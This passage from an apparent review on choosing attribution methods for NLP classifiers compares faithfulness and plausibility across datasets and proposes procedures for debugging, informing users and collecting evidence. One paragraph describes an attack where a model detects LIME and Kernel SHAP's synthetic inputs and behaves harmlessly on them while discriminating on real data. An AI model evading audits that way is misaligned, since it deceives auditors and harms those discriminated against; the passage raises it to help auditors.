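Choosing by plausibility reduces faithfulness most on MultiRC. Attention's comprehensiveness there is 0.036, barely above the random level of 0.029, while LIME's is 0.213. A developer who chose attention over LIME would gain 0.036 in AUPRC but lose almost all of LIME's advantage over random in comprehensiveness. On e-SNLI and FEVER, LIME is best on both scores, so choosing by plausibility does not reduce faithfulness.

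Choosing by plausibility loses 0.063 on average over the seven datasets, slightly less than the 0.080 lost by picking one of the three methods at random. That advantage comes entirely from FEVER and e-SNLI. On the other five datasets, choosing by plausibility loses 0.089 on average, compared with 0.051 for a random pick. Always using LIME would lose only 0.006 over all seven.

These figures may overstate the loss in faithfulness, because LIME works in much the same way as the deletion test. If the choice is only between attention and gradients, attention's loss on MultiRC falls to 0.041. The loss also depends on which faithfulness score is used. The loss from choosing attention is 0.131 on MultiRC but only 0.004 on Movie Reviews when measured by sufficiency.

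### A procedure for each purpose

DeYoung and colleagues note that an explanation's quality depends on its intended use and decline to favour any one score. The procedure below combines published recommendations with the experimental results. The numbers of tests it gives are suggested minimums, since no agreed standard exists.

| Purpose | Choose by | Compare with | Faithfulness tests |
|---|---|---|---|
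| Debugging or auditing a model | Faithfulness | Random rankings, the same method on a model with random weights, and human rationales of equal length | Three: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a planted cue |
| Informing a user | How well users separate right predictions from wrong ones | No explanation, a blind highlighter, the user alone and the model alone | Two, to rule out unfaithful methods before the user study |
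| Collecting evidence passages | Plausibility | Random rankings, a program trained on human rationales, and agreement between annotators | None, unless users will take the passages as the model's reasons |

A developer who is debugging or auditing a model wants to know what the model relies on, including things no annotator would mark, so plausibility should play no part in the choice of method. The developer can first discard any method that doesn't beat random rankings by more than the variation between training runs. The deletion tests should include both deleting words and masking them, because a method can do well on only one of the two.

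The third test should not depend on deletion. Sarpong and Commey recommend the planted-word test that Bastings and colleagues used. The planted cue should resemble the suspected fault. For example, if two words together are suspected of triggering a prediction, the test should plant a pair of words. The test should also use the same architecture as the model being explained, since the best method on BERT was not the best on an LSTM.

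If the remaining methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest checking whether they explain the same output and divide the text into the same units, whether they use the same baseline and handle missing words the same way, and whether more samples would change the result, before treating the disagreement as real. Fel recommends looking at methods from different families, because methods in the same family tend to give similar explanations.

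An auditor has an extra reason to use several families. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates on real data, but LIME and Kernel SHAP produce harmless-looking explanations for it because the model can detect the unnatural inputs they create and behave differently on them. Hsia and colleagues inflated deletion scores in a similar way, so an auditor shouldn't rely on scores that the developer supplies.

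**Informing a user.** *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) recommends testing explanations on the actual task with the people who will use them, or on a simpler task that keeps its essential features. It points out that someone who reads an explanation of why a claim is misleading may find it both plausible and faithful, and still share the claim on social media.

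The test should measure separately how often users accept correct predictions and how often they accept wrong ones, because explanations that merely persuade would also raise the overall acceptance rate. Such studies can be fairly cheap. Colin and colleagues used about 30 participants per group and put the cost at $50 per method per task, though doctors or lawyers would cost far more than online workers.

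*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations improve decisions when they help people check the answer. A reader can check a claim about an album's release date from a highlighted sentence that states the date, but not from a highlighted "the". Jin and colleagues suggest telling users how often wrong predictions come with convincing explanations, and showing them the second most likely label with its own explanation so that they can compare it with the first.

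Plausibility is the right score when the goal is to collect evidence passages. A medical coder looking for the sentence that supports a diagnosis needs information about the text, not the model, so a program that highlights evidence without using the model is a legitimate tool. One of DeYoung and colleagues' systems contains such a program, a BERT model that learns from human rationales to select sentences before a separate model makes the prediction. Its token F1 on FEVER was 0.812, close to the 0.871 that people scored against the existing annotations on a small sample. On BoolQ it was only 0.134, compared with 0.617 for people. An attribution method is worth using for this purpose only if it beats such a program, or if there are too few human rationales to train one.

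Recall matters as much as precision when missing a passage would have serious consequences, so the test set should contain texts in which annotators marked all the evidence. The software should label the results as supporting passages. If it presents them as the reasons for the model's output, they need the same faithfulness tests as any other explanation.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution methods. It covers the model and the exact output explained, what counts as a feature, how the scores were processed, the baseline, how missing features were treated, and the number of samples. It also includes at least one check with random weights or shuffled training labels, one faithfulness score, and one stability score, which measures how much an attribution changes after a small change to the input. The last item is a statement of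 known weaknesses. In one of their examples, which involves a credit model, the method understates the joint effect of income and debt ratio because the two are correlated.

The checklist doesn't require a plausibility score. Studies that include one should report it separately from faithfulness, as *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) advises, because an average of the two can hide a method's failure on one. They should give the random baseline for each score and report plausibility separately for correct and incorrect predictions. They should also publish results for every method they tried, since Nauta and colleagues warn that researchers often rely on a few examples that look reasonable and may have been hand-picked.
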